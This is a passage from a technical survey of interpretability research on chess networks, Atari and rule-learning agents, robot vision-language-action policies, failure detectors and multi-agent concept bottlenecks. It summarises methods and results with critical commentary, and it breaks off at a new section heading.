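An SAE learns to reproduce its own input, while a transcoder learns to predict the output of the feed-forward step from its input vector $x$. Here, TopK keeps the 30 largest of the 16,384 entries of $z$ for each square and sets the rest to zero. Each remaining entry adds a fixed direction, a column of $W_D$, to the output.

Low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa) does the same for the attention step. It replaces the layer's 32 attention heads with 16,384 much simpler ones, each of which moves a single number between squares:

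$$A^h = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{xW_Q^h\,(xW_K^h)^\top}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right), \qquad z_i^h = \sum_j A_{ij}^h\,(w_V^h)^\top x_j$$

Here $h$ is one of these small heads, which the researchers also call features, and $d_h$ is the length of the vectors it compares. $A_{ij}^h$ is the weight of square $j$ in the sum for square $i$, and $(w_V^h)^\top x_j$ is the number it multiplies. The feature then adds $z_i^h$ times a fixed direction to the vector for square $i$. Again, only 30 features are active on each square. Since $z_i^h$ is a sum over squares, researchers can trace a signal to its source, for example from h7 back to a bishop on d3.

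The substitutes' average error was up to about 30% of the size of the original output, and the fit was worst for attention in the middle layers. The researchers therefore kept the original network running in their experiments and used the substitutes to decide what to change in it. This keeps reconstruction errors out of the network's play, but the explanation will still miss anything the substitutes fail to capture.

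### Building a reasoning pathway

A reasoning pathway is a graph of the features that affect one particular move and the links between them. To build it, the researchers first record every active feature in a position. They then remove one feature $f$ at a time by subtracting its contribution, and measure the change in the probability of the move $m$:

$$\tilde h = h - a_f w_f, \qquad \text{Eff}(f,m) = \tilde P(m) - P(m)$$

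where $a_f$ is the feature's activation, $w_f$ its output direction, and $\tilde P$ the probability after the change. In the main case study, they kept the 200 features with the largest effects. Next they removed each of these in turn and measured the relative change in the activation of every later feature on the list:

$$\text{Eff}(f_i,f_j) = \frac{\tilde a_j - a_j}{a_j}$$

They drew a link if the effect was larger than about 10%. Finally, they grouped features with similar meanings to make the graph readable.

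Because the researchers remove one feature at a time, they may miss pairs of features that carry the same information.

### A missed mate in one

In the main case study, White can checkmate immediately by taking the h7 pawn with the queen (Qxh7). BT4 gives this move only 28.8%. It gives 35.8% to fxg7, a pawn capture with check, and 26.1% to Qxd7, another queen capture.

The mate works because White's bishop on d3 protects the queen on h7. Three Lorsa features, in layers 1, 7 and 8, carry this information from d3 to h7. Cutting that connection in all three lowered the probability of the mate from 28.8% to 23.4%. Subtracting twice each feature's contribution lowered it to 0.7%. The researchers argue that the doubled subtraction makes up for similar features elsewhere. But it also leaves a negative amount of each feature, so some of the drop may come from putting the network into an unnatural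 state.

The mate also depends on Black's rook on f7 being unable to defend h7, because Black's own knight on g7 blocks it. One feature marks this rook's defence, and it is active on g7 but not on h7. When the researchers copied its activation from g7 to h7, the probability of the mate fell from 28.8% to 9.3%, and several later features for queen attacks on h7 weakened or switched off. This is the most convincing experiment of the case study, because the edit falsely marks h7 as defended by the rook and the mate became less likely, as a chess player would expect if the rook could capture the queen there.

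These features explain why the network considers the mate, but not why it prefers another move. To explain that preference, the researchers looked at White's pawn on g2, which plays no part in the mate. Removing the pawn raised the probability of Qxh7 to 91.7%. Leaving the pawn in place but ablating one first-layer feature that detects it raised the probability to 90.6%.

The researchers' explanation is that the pawn makes White's position look secure, which biases the network towards cautious moves. The pawn protects White's queen on h3, and ablating the pawn feature weakened a later feature for queen exchanges by 37%. But when they suppressed the queen-exchange feature directly, the mate gained only 3.6 percentage points, compared with the 62-point rise they wanted to explain.

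The logits suggest a simpler explanation for much of the change in probabilities. Ablating the pawn feature raised the mate's logit by 1.49 but lowered those of fxg7 and Qxd7 by 3.05 and 4.19. The alternatives may be worse moves when no pawn protects the queen. The experiment clearly shows that the feature represents the pawn and that the pawn affects the choice, but it is weaker evidence that excessive caution caused the mistake.

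In other positions, the pathways looked more like sound chess reasoning. In a mate in two that begins with a knight sacrifice on g6, features for the later rook mate on h4 fed back to g6, consistent with the earlier evidence of look-ahead. In a harder position, BT4 gave 42.7% probability to the only move that kept White's advantage. The pathway contained several reasons a strong player might give for the move, but the researchers found nothing in it about how White's knights work together.

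### How well the features hold up

Three chess players rated how consistently each feature responded to one kind of situation, on a scale from 1 to 5. Transcoder features averaged 4.15, Lorsa features 3.73 and raw neurons 2.05. The raters did not see which squares the Lorsa features drew on, which may have lowered the Lorsa score.

The researchers also wrote rules for some of the features and checked them by program:

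| What the feature seems to mark | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| An opposing knight | 100% | 100% |
| Squares the player's knight can reach | 100% | 61.3% |
| Squares an opposing rook defends along its row | 99.3% | 23.8% |
| Where the player's queen or rook can give mate | 64.5% | 75.2% |
| Where the opposing queen threatens mate | 67.0% | 10.0% |
| The square the preferred move starts from | 88.0% | 1.7% |

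Low recall means that the label is too broad. The last feature usually marks the starting square when it is active, but it is almost never active, so it must respond to a narrower kind of move that nobody has identified. The researchers chose these features because they could interpret them, so the table does not show what share of the dictionary is interpretable.

To see whether different moves rely on different features, they compared the network's two most probable moves in many positions. For each move they took the 100 most influential features, $V_1$ and $V_2$, and computed the overlap:

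$$O = \frac{|V_1 \cap V_2|}{|V_1 \cup V_2|}$$

The overlap averaged 7.05%, or about 13 shared features out of 100, compared with the 0.17% expected for random sets. The overlap was 1.63% when the network strongly preferred one move and 13.7% when both moves started from the same square.

Removing a feature also affected its own pathway far more than the rival pathway. In positions where the network was confident, removal changed later features in the same pathway by 67.1% on average (cohesion) and those in the rival pathway by 1.8% (coupling).

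The researchers describe this as parallel reasoning about candidate moves. The architecture explains part of this parallelism, because the policy head scores each move from that move's two squares, and influential features gather on those squares in later layers. Search requires the network to compare the moves' outcomes, so parallel pathways alone do not amount to search. If the network made that comparison before the policy head, the coupling between the pathways might be stronger, although an average over many pairs of features could hide a few important links.

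All of these findings come from one network. Many of its features are hard to explain, and language models could not label them reliably, so the work depends on people who know chess well. The detailed pathways cover only a handful of positions, and no one knows how often a pathway would satisfactorily explain a randomly chosen move.

### Features in networks that imitate people

Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, trained a cross-layer transcoder on Maia-3, the network that predicts human moves at a given rating. An ordinary transcoder feature contributes to the output of one layer. A cross-layer feature can also contribute to later ones, so the dictionary does not need a new copy of the same feature at each layer. With $z_i$ as the features read at layer $i$, the predicted output of layer $j$ is

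$$\hat y_j = \sum_{i \le j}\left(W_{i\to j}\,z_i + b_{i \to j}\right)$$

This transcoder covered only two adjacent layers of an early version of the network. Many of its 8,192 features responded to forks, pins and other tactics, most strongly on the squares involved. Monroe and colleagues could not interpret some features from the positions that activated them most until they saw which square was active. They published the first 20 features from each layer, which is a fairer sample than the best ones. They did not alter any features to test their effect on moves, and they call the results preliminary.

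In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on the earlier Maia-2. They used positions where the network blunders when set to imitate a low-rated player but finds the best move when set to imitate a high-rated one. A program labelled 172 concepts in these positions, such as a threat to a particular piece. Probes detected the concepts with about 96% accuracy regardless of the rating, so the network still encoded this information when imitating weak players.

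The researchers then trained an SAE, found the features most closely associated with each concept, and amplified them. At the lowest ratings, the network now chose the best move in 42.7% of positions, up from 14.4%. Amplifying random features raised the figure only to 16.3%, while retraining just the output layer for each concept raised it to 82.8%. These results are broader causal evidence than a few case studies, but the researchers tuned the strength of the intervention separately for each concept and rating, and chose positions that the network could already solve at a higher setting.

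### Contrasting good and bad lines

The dictionaries described so far treat each position separately, but a plan spans several moves. Poupart (2024), in *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, tried to find features of plans by comparing good lines of play with worse ones from the same position. The method builds on the comparisons Schut and colleagues used to find new concepts in AlphaZero.

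The SAE receives Leela's activations for the starting position together with those for a position reached later in one of the lines. It divides its features into common ones, $c$, and differentiating ones, $d$, and training adds the loss

$$L_{\text{contrast}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert c^+ - c^-\rVert_1 + \lVert d^+ \odot d^-\rVert_1\right]$$

where + marks the good line and − the worse one. The first term pushes the common features to have the same values in both lines. The second penalises any differentiating feature that is active in both. If White's king stays castled throughout but only the good line opens a file for the rook, the castled king belongs in $c$ and the open file in $d$.

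The separation worked poorly. A linear probe was used to classify positions as coming from a good line or a worse one. Its F1 score was 0.566 with the differentiating features and 0.537 with the common ones, which were supposed to contain no information about this difference. Some features looked meaningful, such as one for threats by rooks, but Poupart hand-picked the examples and did not test whether changing the features altered Leela's play. The method is a reasonable way to look for plans, although it has not yet identified any.

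### Dictionaries for agents trained by reward

DuPlessie (2026), in *Dead Feature Counts in Sparse Autoencoders Predict Underlying Deep Q Networks' Effectiveness*, trained 24 deep Q-networks, which estimate a value for each action, on the Atari game Ms. Pacman. Each network had its own SAE, with 2,048 features for a layer of 512 neurons. Between 70% and 85% of the features were dead, meaning they never activated in 2,500 games. In 17 of the 24 SAEs, fewer than 512 features were live. These layers may therefore lack superposition, the representation of more features than neurons, which is the usual reason for training an SAE.

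The best agents tended to have a moderate number of live features, and those with very few or very many did worse. A curve with this shape explained 33% of the variation in scores ($p = 0.015$). DuPlessie suggests that the SAEs may be finding the right number of features for the game. This result is tentative because it comes from 24 networks and was not tested on new ones. A weak agent may also encounter fewer kinds of situation, which would leave more features unused regardless of how its network works.

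One live feature was most active when the player had just collected a power-up in the bottom-right corner, and it made moves back down or to the right less likely. Another was active in two different situations, even though the SAE had plenty of unused features that could have separated them. A larger dictionary would therefore probably not have separated them either.

In *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) chose a task where they knew what the agent had to work out. In the Game of Hidden Rules, the agent sorts nine objects into four buckets. One of two rules determines which bucket each shape belongs in, and no shape has the same bucket under both rules. The agent is a transformer trained first on examples and then with an actor-critic method. Its only feedback during play is whether each move was accepted. It usually starts by following one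 of the rules and switches to the other if its first move fails.

Some SAE features matched parts of this strategy. One was active at the start of episodes when the agent put a circle in bucket 1. This move succeeded about half the time, as expected from a guess between two rules. Another was active when the agent correctly put squares in bucket 2, which happens only under the other rule.

For each shape and bucket, Tan and colleagues collected all features with at least 80% precision. At least one of these features was on in 78.5% of the decisions involving a given shape and in every decision involving a given bucket. But each feature adds its own false alarms, and when any feature in a bucket's group was on, the agent chose that bucket only 51.3% of the time. The SAE was also trained to predict the agent's action scores, so it is unsurprising that its features reflect the chosen bucket.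 A harder test would be to find a feature for the rule the agent currently assumes, change it after an accepted move, and see whether the agent switches to the other rule.

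## Robot policies and vision-language-action models

Most of the agents described so far choose from a short list of moves, so researchers can ask how likely each move is at a given layer. A robot policy outputs continuous numbers, such as a target angle for each joint. The logit lens could turn a middle layer's activations into such numbers, but none of them would represent "grasp the cup". *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) points out that a robot achieves something meaningful only after many correct steps in a row.

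The effect of a command also depends on the robot's body and surroundings. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes this with a standard equation from control theory:

$$\dot{x} = f_0(x) + \sum_i f_i(x)\,u^i$$

Here $x$ is the physical state of the robot and its surroundings, $\dot{x}$ is how fast it changes, and the $u^i$ are the commands. $f_0$ is the change that happens without any command, such as falling, and $f_i$ is the effect of command $i$ in the current state. The same downward command lowers a gripper in free air but presses it against a table. The paper therefore treats a concept as a quantity of the physical state, such as the height of a cup. To test whether a feature controls that quantity, researchers have to let the robot act. Each altered action then changes the network's next input, so a small edit can lead to a very different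 movement.

### A virtual rodent

Merel, Aldarondo and colleagues (2019), in *Deep neuroethology of a virtual rodent*, used reinforcement learning to train a network that controls a simulated rat with 38 degrees of freedom. Depending on the task, the rat had to jump over gaps, collect orbs in a maze, climb out of a hilly bowl, or tap an orb twice with 800 milliseconds between taps. The network had to identify the task from the rat's camera.

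The network had two recurrent parts, a core and a set of policy layers. The core learned only from predicting value. The policy layers used the core's output, along with signals from the body, to produce movements. Activity in the core typically changed over 1 to 10 seconds, while activity in the policy layers changed within a second.

Merel and colleagues studied what the layers represented by checking whether moments with similar movements also had similar activations. The activations matched posture and behaviour better than they matched the forces in the joints, even in layers close to the output. The policy layers encoded fast movements in much the same way across tasks, whereas the core's activity differed from task to task.

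Many units were active only at a particular point in a movement. Between the two taps, units peaked in sequence, covering the whole interval. Along suitable axes, the policy layers' activity traced loops, and the fastest loop followed the phase of the running stride.

They then intervened in two of the trained agents. When they held 64 neurons in the last policy layer at their average values, this disrupted a spinning jump. When they did the same to core neurons, the rodent still jumped but sometimes missed the orb. Replaying the activity recorded during a spin could make the rodent spin, depending on its posture, and this worked more reliably in layers near the output. These tests support a division between choosing a behaviour and carrying it out, but the training method had partly built in that division.

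### Rhythms in walking networks

Loops like these are weak evidence that a network has its own representation of a gait. In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) found them in agents that played maze and platform games. When an agent repeated the same level, its hidden state settled into a loop and returned to it after a disturbance, which they attribute partly to the repeating observations. A walking body also sends its network a repeating signal, so a loop could come from the body as well as from the network's memory.

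Rush, Heckman and colleagues (2023), in *A Population-Level Analysis of Neural Dynamics in Robust Legged Robots*, set the controllers' recurrent state to zero during walking to separate the role of memory from that of sensory input. Controllers that were easily knocked off balance kept walking, which suggests that they relied more on sensory input than on memory. Rush, Jayaram and Humbert (2023), in *From Data-Fitting to Discovery*, found directions in activation space that separated different walking speeds.

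In *Visualizing Latent Phase Structures in Locomotion Policies*, Yasui, Matuki and Sato (2026) identified regular phases of movement in three simulated bodies. They took the phases from the policies' trajectories, so the result describes how the bodies move and does not show that any part of the network represents the phase. The paper extends an earlier analysis of one of the bodies, *Uncovering Latent Phase Structures and Branching Logic in Locomotion Policies* (2026).

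Legged robots may also need information they cannot sense directly. *SleepWalking* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a controller to walk over rough ground without seeing it. Linear probes could recover information about the body and terrain right up to the layer before the output, but an extra training objective had required the network to make this information recoverable.

### From images and instructions to motor commands

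A vision-language-action (VLA) model takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", and outputs motor commands. Developers usually start with a network trained on images and text, then train it to copy recorded robot demonstrations. OpenVLA, which has 7 billion weights, represents each action as seven tokens, each with one of 256 values. $\pi_{0.5}$, which has 3 billion weights, has a vision-language backbone and a separate "action expert" that turns random noise into a series of continuous commands.

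Like a decision transformer, a VLA trained this way learns from recordings rather than from the consequences of its own actions. Findings about VLAs therefore may not hold for robot policies trained by reinforcement learning.

### Steering speed and direction

Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, steered VLAs through the neurons of their feed-forward layers. The output of such a layer is a sum:

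$$\text{FFN}(x) = \sum_i f_i(x)\,w_i$$

Each neuron has a fixed output vector $w_i$, and its activation $f_i(x)$ sets how much of that vector the layer adds. Häon and colleagues worked out which tokens each vector made more likely. After robot training, many vectors still made groups of related words more likely, and the proportion was about the same as before. The method can therefore find neurons for "slow" or "up" even though the model outputs only motor commands.

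They then fixed the activations of 10 or 20 such neurons at a chosen value and tested OpenVLA on ten tasks from LIBERO, a collection of simulated tabletop tasks. The gripper moved 27.73% farther on average with the "fast" neurons than with the "slow" ones, though the effect ranged from negligible to large. Activating "up" neurons in the late layers moved the gripper about 12 times as far as activating them in the early layers.

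On a physical UR5 arm, the researchers used a related model, $\pi_0$-FAST, fine-tuned on demonstrations that varied in height or speed. Steering with the "low" neurons lowered the arm's path and steering with the "slow" neurons shortened its predicted movements, but "high" and "fast" gave about the same results as no steering. Adding the words to the instruction had a weaker effect than steering. In the speed test, the arm carried out only the unsteered commands while the researchers recorded what the steered model would have done, so only the height test included feedback from the steered movement.

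### When VLAs ignore the instruction

Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, compared five VLAs and ACT, a small policy without language input. The six models have between 80 million and 7 billion weights. The table shows how often the VLAs succeeded with the correct instruction and with an empty one. The scene largely reveals what to do in the "object" tasks but leaves several possibilities open in the "goal" tasks.

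| Model | Object tasks, correct | Object tasks, empty | Goal tasks, correct | Goal tasks, empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 91.0% | 31.6% | 92.6% | 5.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100.0% | 96.0% | 98.0% | 12.0% |
| X-VLA | 100.0% | 60.0% | 94.0% | 10.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 93.0% | 70.0% | 97.0% | 0.0% |
| SmolVLA | 89.2% | 0.0% | – | – |

Grant and colleagues conclude that most of the models rely on the instruction mainly when the scene does not determine the goal. OpenVLA-OFT fits this conclusion well, but SmolVLA clearly doesn't on these tasks, and $\pi_{0.5}$ also lost most of its successes. Even so, $\pi_{0.5}$ can ignore what an instruction means, and when told not to do a task, it did the task anyway in 29 of 30 attempts. Probes could identify the type of instruction with over 99% accuracy in every VLA, so the models represented this information even when it had little effect on their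 behaviour.

### Transplanting activations between tasks

Grant and colleagues also recorded a model's activations during task A and inserted them, step by step, while the model was doing task B in another scene. At each step they compared the resulting action with the actions for the two tasks:

$$\Delta_t = \cos(a_t^{\text{inserted}}, a_t^A) - \cos(a_t^{\text{inserted}}, a_t^B)$$

The override rate is the share of steps at which the action was closer to task A, excluding near-ties. It was 99.6% for $\pi_{0.5}$, 99.8% for X-VLA, 96.4% for OpenVLA-OFT, 57.0% for GR00T and 52.1% for SmolVLA. X-VLA's rate excludes 60% of its steps as near-ties, and GR00T's rate fell to 6.7% when the researchers compared the gripper's velocity instead of the commands.

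They repeated the experiment with $\pi_{0.5}$ on a physical UR10e arm. The robot carried out the transplanted task in all 26 attempts in one direction (from stacking blocks to moving a soft toy) and in 18 of 26 in the other. It never did so without a transplant, and did so once in 48 attempts with random activations of the same size. They then moved the object 10 to 15 cm from its position during recording. With the transplant, the arm went to the old location in all 50 attempts.

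Grant and colleagues conclude that the models learn movements tied to fixed coordinates, which would explain why VLAs often fail when someone moves an object slightly. But the transplant into $\pi_{0.5}$ replaced the action expert's activations in the last two of its 18 layers. Little computation remains after that, so we would expect the robot to repeat the recorded movement, as it did. Without the transplant, the policy reached for the object in its new place. The late activations therefore seem to specify a movement to a location, but earlier layers can still use the scene to choose that location.

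Edits to the vision-language part are better evidence of where the model represents its goal. In four of the five VLAs, changing activations at the instruction's position restored the choice of goal when the instruction was missing, while random edits and edits for the wrong task did not.

### Features tied to events

Jin and colleagues looked for SAE features that change at important moments in a movement. Their method works in four steps:

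1. It reduces the gripper's path to a few key points, chosen so that straight lines between them stay close to the real path.
2. It groups similar key points from repeated attempts, using camera images, the gripper's position and whether it is open, and the time.
3. It scores each feature by whether its activation spikes, rises or falls around these events.
4. It removes the highest-scoring features one at a time and lets the robot act.

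Many of the events correspond to grasping or releasing an object. But the method finds them from the gripper's motion, without contact or force sensors, so it can miss a slip that doesn't change the gripper's path.

In OpenVLA's last layer, removing a high-scoring feature lowered the success rate from 68.0% to 48.8% on average. Removing features chosen for high activation near events lowered it to 63.8%, and removing random ones had almost no effect. In $\pi_{0.5}$, removing single features from the backbone had little effect, but removing almost any highly active feature from the action expert reduced success to near zero, so event timing did not help identify the important ones.

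Amplifying a feature sometimes had a more specific effect. One feature in $\pi_{0.5}$'s action expert made the robot lift a bowl 7.2 cm higher, and the robot still completed all 20 attempts. However, a randomly chosen feature raised the bowl by 6.1 cm in another task, so finding such an effect did not require the event scores. On a physical robot, suppressing features moved the arm farther from the coloured chips it was supposed to approach, but Jin and colleagues could not reliably control which colour it chose.

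Their results also show that an SAE can reconstruct activations closely and still ruin behaviour. One SAE explained 99.9% of the variance in a middle layer of OpenVLA, but the robot failed every task when the SAE's reconstruction replaced the real activations. Small errors can push action tokens into the wrong bins and build up as the robot moves. Grant and colleagues also found that success in $\pi_{0.5}$ fell from 81% to 3% when the SAE averaged over all action tokens, which removed the differences between stages of the movement.

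### Predicting failure

A robot's activations can also indicate that an attempt is going wrong. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on individual tokens and named features by comparing them with facts such as "bowl grasped" or "gripper closing next". They kept a name only if it was correct at least 90% of the time on new attempts. A linear model then raised an alarm based on how long each named feature had been active and how often it had switched on and off.

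Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026), in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, asked whether a warning of failure comes early enough to help. They restored saved moments from OpenVLA's failed attempts in a simulator and let the policy continue from each. They defined the point of no return as the first tested moment from which the policy's estimated chance of success stayed at or below 10%. This measures only OpenVLA's own ability to recover, so a person might still be able to rescue the attempt after that point.

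The scores below measure how reliably a detector ranks failed attempts above successful ones. As with the Go commentary probes, guessing would score 0.5.

| Test | Named or sparse features | Full activations |
|---|---|---|
| Ahmed and colleagues, $\pi_{0.5}$ in simulation | 0.991 | 0.988 |
| Ahmed and colleagues, physical robot, stove task | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Ahmed and colleagues, physical robot, cup task | 0.60 | 0.61 |
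| Rogers and colleagues, all time steps | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Rogers and colleagues, before the point of no return | 0.71 | 0.65 |

Sparse features did about as well as full activations, so their main advantage is that people can inspect them. In simulation, Ahmed and colleagues' sparse-feature detector caught 99% of $\pi_{0.5}$'s failures and raised false alarms in 3% of successful attempts. Its median alarm came 10 steps after the failure had begun, compared with 25 steps for the detector that used full activations. On the physical robot, the margins of error for both detectors included chance-level performance.

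Rogers and colleagues' detector gave earlier but less reliable warnings. At a low alarm threshold, it warned before the point of no return in 88% of failures, a median of 190 steps ahead, but raised false alarms in 64% of successful attempts. At a high threshold, it raised false alarms in 14% of successful attempts and warned in time in 33% of failures, a median of 70 steps ahead.

Part of this success may come from identifying the task. OpenVLA succeeded in 80% of attempts at one of the ten tasks and 12% at another, so knowing the task helps predict the outcome. The detector used activations from the camera image, which usually reveals the task. Rogers and colleagues compared it with a baseline that always predicts the more common outcome at each time step. Beating that baseline does not show that the detector detected anything going wrong, because the baseline ignores the task. A baseline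 that used each task's success rate would be a better comparison.

Late predictions are also easier than early ones. In *VLA-Scope* (2026), which tests robots under changes such as a moved camera, the score rose from 0.69 after 10 steps to 0.92 after 120. By then, 525 of the 751 successful attempts had finished. The useful warning time also depends on the type of failure. In one set of $\pi_{0.5}$ tests in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026), attempts that went for the wrong target failed after 6.8 seconds on average, compared with 15.2 seconds for failed placements. *FailureSpot* (2026) therefore trains its detector partly on labels for individual moments. The detector raised alarms before the average start of failure at its most accurate setting.

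### Do these features cause failure?

Rogers and colleagues found a feature that was active when the robot's arm hovered almost motionless near its target. Of the 30 attempts in which the feature was most active, 29 failed. The researchers did not test what happens when the feature is changed, so it may only reflect that the robot is stuck rather than cause the failure.

Ahmed and colleagues changed features to test whether they affect movement. In OpenVLA, forcing a feature on moved the arm in the named direction for 12 of 14 motion concepts. In $\pi_{0.5}$, it moved the arm the opposite way. Forcing on the feature for movement along +x reduced the share of such movements from 36% to 6%, so a feature that accurately predicts a movement may not cause it. Neither result shows that a feature caused a particular failure. To test that directly, researchers could correct the feature before the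 point of no return and check whether the robot recovers more often than after a random edit of the same size.

The closest evidence comes from a 2026 study by Miao and colleagues, cited by Grant and colleagues. Pushing one layer's activations towards those typical of successful attempts made three VLAs succeed more often. This shows that such activations can affect the outcome, but not which named feature caused the failures.

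### Does a feature survive a change of task, scene or robot?

A feature is more useful if it keeps its meaning outside the situations in which researchers found it. The studies tested this in different ways:

| Study | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Merel and colleagues | Task | Policy layers encoded fast movements similarly; the core did not |
| Häon and colleagues | Task or model | Some vectors changed meaning |
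| Jin and colleagues | Task within a LIBERO collection | Removing features did similar harm on other tasks |
| Ahmed and colleagues | Starting positions and one new task | Some features kept their names |
| Grant and colleagues | Position of an object | Transplanted activations led to the old location |

Researchers disagree about how many VLA features are general. According to Ahmed and colleagues, earlier work by Swann and colleagues classed at most one in ten SAE features as general, and fewer than one in 200 in OpenVLA. The rest responded to only a few attempts or scenes. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this partly to averaging all the tokens in a frame. Their own test on new attempts is stricter about what a feature means, but it covers only features that match a concept on their list, so it does not show that most features generalise.

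Mai, Zhu and Do (2026), in *Beyond Task Success*, also compared VLAs with policies that predict how the scene will change. Features related to future states were clearest in a policy that predicts the future before it acts. Mai and colleagues sorted features into memorised and general ones largely by their activation patterns, such as how many attempts they appeared in, but a feature can appear in many attempts and still mean something different in each.

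There is much less evidence about whether features transfer between robots. Jin et al. and Ahmed et al. both trained new SAEs for their physical robots, so finding similar concepts there does not show that the original features would have worked. Testing that would require one policy that can control two different arms, so that features found on the first arm could be tested unchanged on the second.

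## Agents that play and communicate with other agents

When several agents share an environment, the next state depends on what all of them do:

$$s_{t+1} \sim T(s_t, a_t^1, \dots, a_t^N)$$

Here $T$ is the rules of the environment and $a_t^i$ is the action of agent $i$ at step $t$. Each agent chooses only its own action, so it has to predict the other agents' actions to predict the result. A player defending a flag may need to know where the attackers are, which way they are facing, whether they plan to come round the left or the right, and where its teammate will be by then. The agent has to remember some of this because players move out of sight, and it can only infer a plan from behaviour. But a good defence doesn't prove that an agent represents plans, because a defender that just moves towards the nearest attacker will often end up on the correct side.

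### Capture the Flag

Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, trained agents to play Capture the Flag in a modified version of Quake III Arena. Two teams of two try to carry off each other's flag, and players can tag opponents to send them back to base. Each agent saw only its own first-person view and could not send messages. Thirty agents trained with and against each other on random maps for about 450,000 games, and eventually won more often than strong human players.

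To find out what information an agent held, the researchers wrote 40 yes-or-no questions, such as whether it had recently seen its teammate. They posed each question about five moments, from 20 frames in the past to 20 frames in the future, and trained linear probes to read the 200 answers from the agent's recurrent state. The probe for whether both flags were lying away from their bases scored 0.91, compared with 0.70 for a simpler agent trained by self-play (guessing would score 0.5). Information about the agent's own base became decodable first, followed by information about the opponents' base and picking up the flag. Information about tagging and the teammate's situation came later, perhaps because an agent can score while largely ignoring its teammate.

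One neuron was active only when the teammate held the flag. After 45,000 games this information was spread over many neurons, but by about 200,000 games a single neuron represented it. Jaderberg and colleagues called a neuron selective if a single threshold on its activation correctly answered a yes/no question about the game in more than 97% of steps. The best agent had four such neurons and the self-play agent had two. This criterion is weak for rare events, because if the teammate held the flag 2% of the time, always answering "no" would be 98% accurate. The paper's plots of each neuron's activations in different situations are therefore better evidence than the threshold.

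The game also shows the status of the flags on the screen, so an agent can get some of this information without watching other players. Another neuron tracked whether an opponent held the flag, and its gradient-based saliency map suggests that the agent used both sources. The map first highlighted the opponent carrying the flag, then both opponents, and finally the on-screen display once the agent's team had tagged the carrier.

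The evidence for these neurons comes only from decoding and saliency. Agents followed a teammate carrying the flag most often midway through training and then mostly stopped, although this would be an obvious use for the teammate neuron. Activating the neuron when the teammate has no flag would show whether it still affects where the agent goes.

### Policies built around concepts

Some researchers avoid the search for concepts by building them into the network. A concept bottleneck forces the network to estimate a list of predefined concepts and then choose its action from those estimates alone:

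$$\hat c = f(o), \qquad a \sim \pi(a \mid \hat c), \qquad L = L_{\text{RL}} + \lambda \sum_j L_j(c_j, \hat c_j)$$

The first part of the loss is the usual one for reinforcement learning. The second penalises errors in the estimates $\hat c$, so training requires the true value $c_j$ of every concept, which a simulator can supply. Researchers then know where each concept is and can overwrite it, whereas in an ordinary network they would first have to find it. But because the researchers chose the concepts, a bottleneck cannot show which ones an ordinary network would have learned.

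*Concept-Based Understanding of Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (Grupen et al., 2022) applied this design to teams of agents, and *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (Grupen, 2023) describes the experiments in full. In one experiment, two agents made soup in a kitchen with ingredients and tools on both sides, so they could work either together or separately. Grupen overwrote each agent's estimates about its teammate. Reward collapsed for a pair that had divided the work, with one agent fetching tomatoes and the other delivering soup, but did not fall for a pair that worked separately.

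When Grupen overwrote the concepts one at a time, only overwriting the teammate's orientation had an effect. The result was the same when the replacement values were ones the agents normally encountered, so unfamiliar inputs do not explain it. Agents retrained without the orientation concept relied instead on whether the teammate was holding soup. Such narrow conventions may be one reason trained agents often cooperate badly with unfamiliar partners.

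The same method can identify an agent that contributes nothing, because overwriting its estimates about itself does not reduce the team's reward. But the test for coordination detects only agents that respond to each other. If the agents have learned fixed roles, they may work well together without using any information about their teammates.

It can also be hard to tell which agent a policy depends on. In a game where agents collect apples and have to clean a river to make the apples grow, some interventions on one agent also affected a second agent's reward, as if the two were coordinating. Closer analysis suggested that the first agent decided when to collect apples by watching a third agent, which cleaned the river. Overwriting the first agent's estimate of the third agent's orientation made the first agent bump into the second.

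Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, included an opponent's plan among the concepts their agents used. The agents defended a goal against attackers that moved along the left or right side or acted randomly. The other concepts were each attacker's position and orientation, which attacker to pursue, and whether it was close enough to tag. A "hard" policy used only these concepts. A "soft" policy had no position or orientation concepts but could also use information outside its concepts. The table gives the defenders' win rates in two-against-two games, including 20 games per setting with real robots.

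| Policy | Simulation | Simulation, concepts corrected | Robots | Robots, concepts corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard bottleneck | 83% | 84% | 25% | 95% |
| Soft bottleneck | 51% | 55% | 10% | 0% |
| No concepts | 19% | – | 35% | – |

Policies trained in simulation misjudged the real robots' positions and orientations. Correcting only these two concepts raised the hard policy's win rate to 80%, while correcting only the other three left it at 20%. The soft policy had no such estimates to correct.

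When Zabounidis and colleagues forced the plan concept to "left" or "right", the defenders moved to that side, so the policy responded to the predicted plan. But in simulation, a hard policy trained without the concept still won 80% of games, so positions and orientations were apparently enough to defend well against these attackers.

A bottleneck can also hide information. For example, a network might slightly change its estimate of a position to encode something unrelated. The post *universality and hidden information in concept bottleneck* tests for this by replacing all the estimates with the true values, a method from earlier work on image classifiers. If performance does not drop, the network probably uses the concepts roughly as people understand them. In simulation, the hard policy's win rate did not fall with the true values.

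### Referential games

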